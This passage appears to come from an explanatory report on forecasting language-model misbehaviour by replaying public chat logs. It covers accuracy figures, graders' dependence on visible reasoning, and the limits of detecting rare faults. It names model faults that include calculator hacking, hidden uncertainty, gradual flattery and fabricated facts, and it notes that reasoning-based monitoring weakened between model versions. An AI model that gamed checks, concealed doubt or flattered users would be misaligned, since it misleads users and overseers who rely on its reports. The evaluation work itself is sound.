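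Williams and colleagues found that predictions from replaying public conversations were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They got this result even though the public conversations were two to three years old, about two-thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Replaying the public conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would have more of a given fault 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

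GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about its real rate when the old conversations were replayed with it, though the models originally in them didn't have this fault. A conversation can therefore expose a new model's fault without containing an example of it. But forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six faults connected with tools and longer tasks as for the others. Short chats from 2023 are a poor sample of the situations where those faults occur.

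Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it from the grader raised the average error for honesty-related faults from 2.5 to 3.1, which wasn't statistically significant, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. If a model expresses doubt only in its reasoning, a grader who sees only a confident answer can hardly detect that doubt.

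Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the public conversations to compare 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to label misaligned replies. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings placed 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Since WildChat is mostly everyday chat, Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect how well the models handle ordinary problems, such as being unsure of a fact, more than rare and dangerous behaviour.

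They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared preference. A judge from another company would be a better check.

### Faults that a replay can miss

OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even a fault that occurs at exactly that rate would be missing from 37% of replays of 200,000 messages.

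The limit for discovering *new* faults is higher. In 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, the automated search found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out new faults more common than about one in 35,000 replies. A fault just below that rate could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies. The calculation assumes that the search notices every new fault that appears at least ten times, and their only supporting example is calculator hacking.

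Predicting only a single reply can also miss harmful patterns that a new model develops gradually over a conversation, as chatbots that flatter seem to do. A replay can start from a message late in a long conversation, but an older model wrote the earlier replies, so the new model's pattern may never have developed by that point. Early experiments, however, found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns.

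Comparing the forecast with real use can't reveal every error by the automated graders, because the same graders produce both numbers. If they miss half the fabricated facts in both the replay and real use, the forecast looks accurate even though both rates are too low. Many of the grading instructions also rely on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that this kind of monitoring became less effective from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so forecasts of dishonest behaviour may become less reliable.

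OpenAI chose the faults, wrote the grading instructions, owns the conversations and decides whether to release the model. Its willingness to publish unfavourable results makes its findings more credible. But step 5 requires OpenAI to keep its methods stable long enough to check a forecast, which it didn't do for GPT-5.5. It made those forecasts by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4. By the time it released GPT-5.6, it had changed the replay so much that it considered a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates infeasible.

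No outside group appears to have repeated the test. Outsiders can replay WildChat, but they can't compare the results with real rates unless a developer shares those rates. Another AI company could try the whole method on its own users' conversations, and Williams and colleagues encourage others to test how well public data predict the behaviour of their own models. Such tests would show whether the results hold beyond ChatGPT, although each company would again be evaluating its own models.
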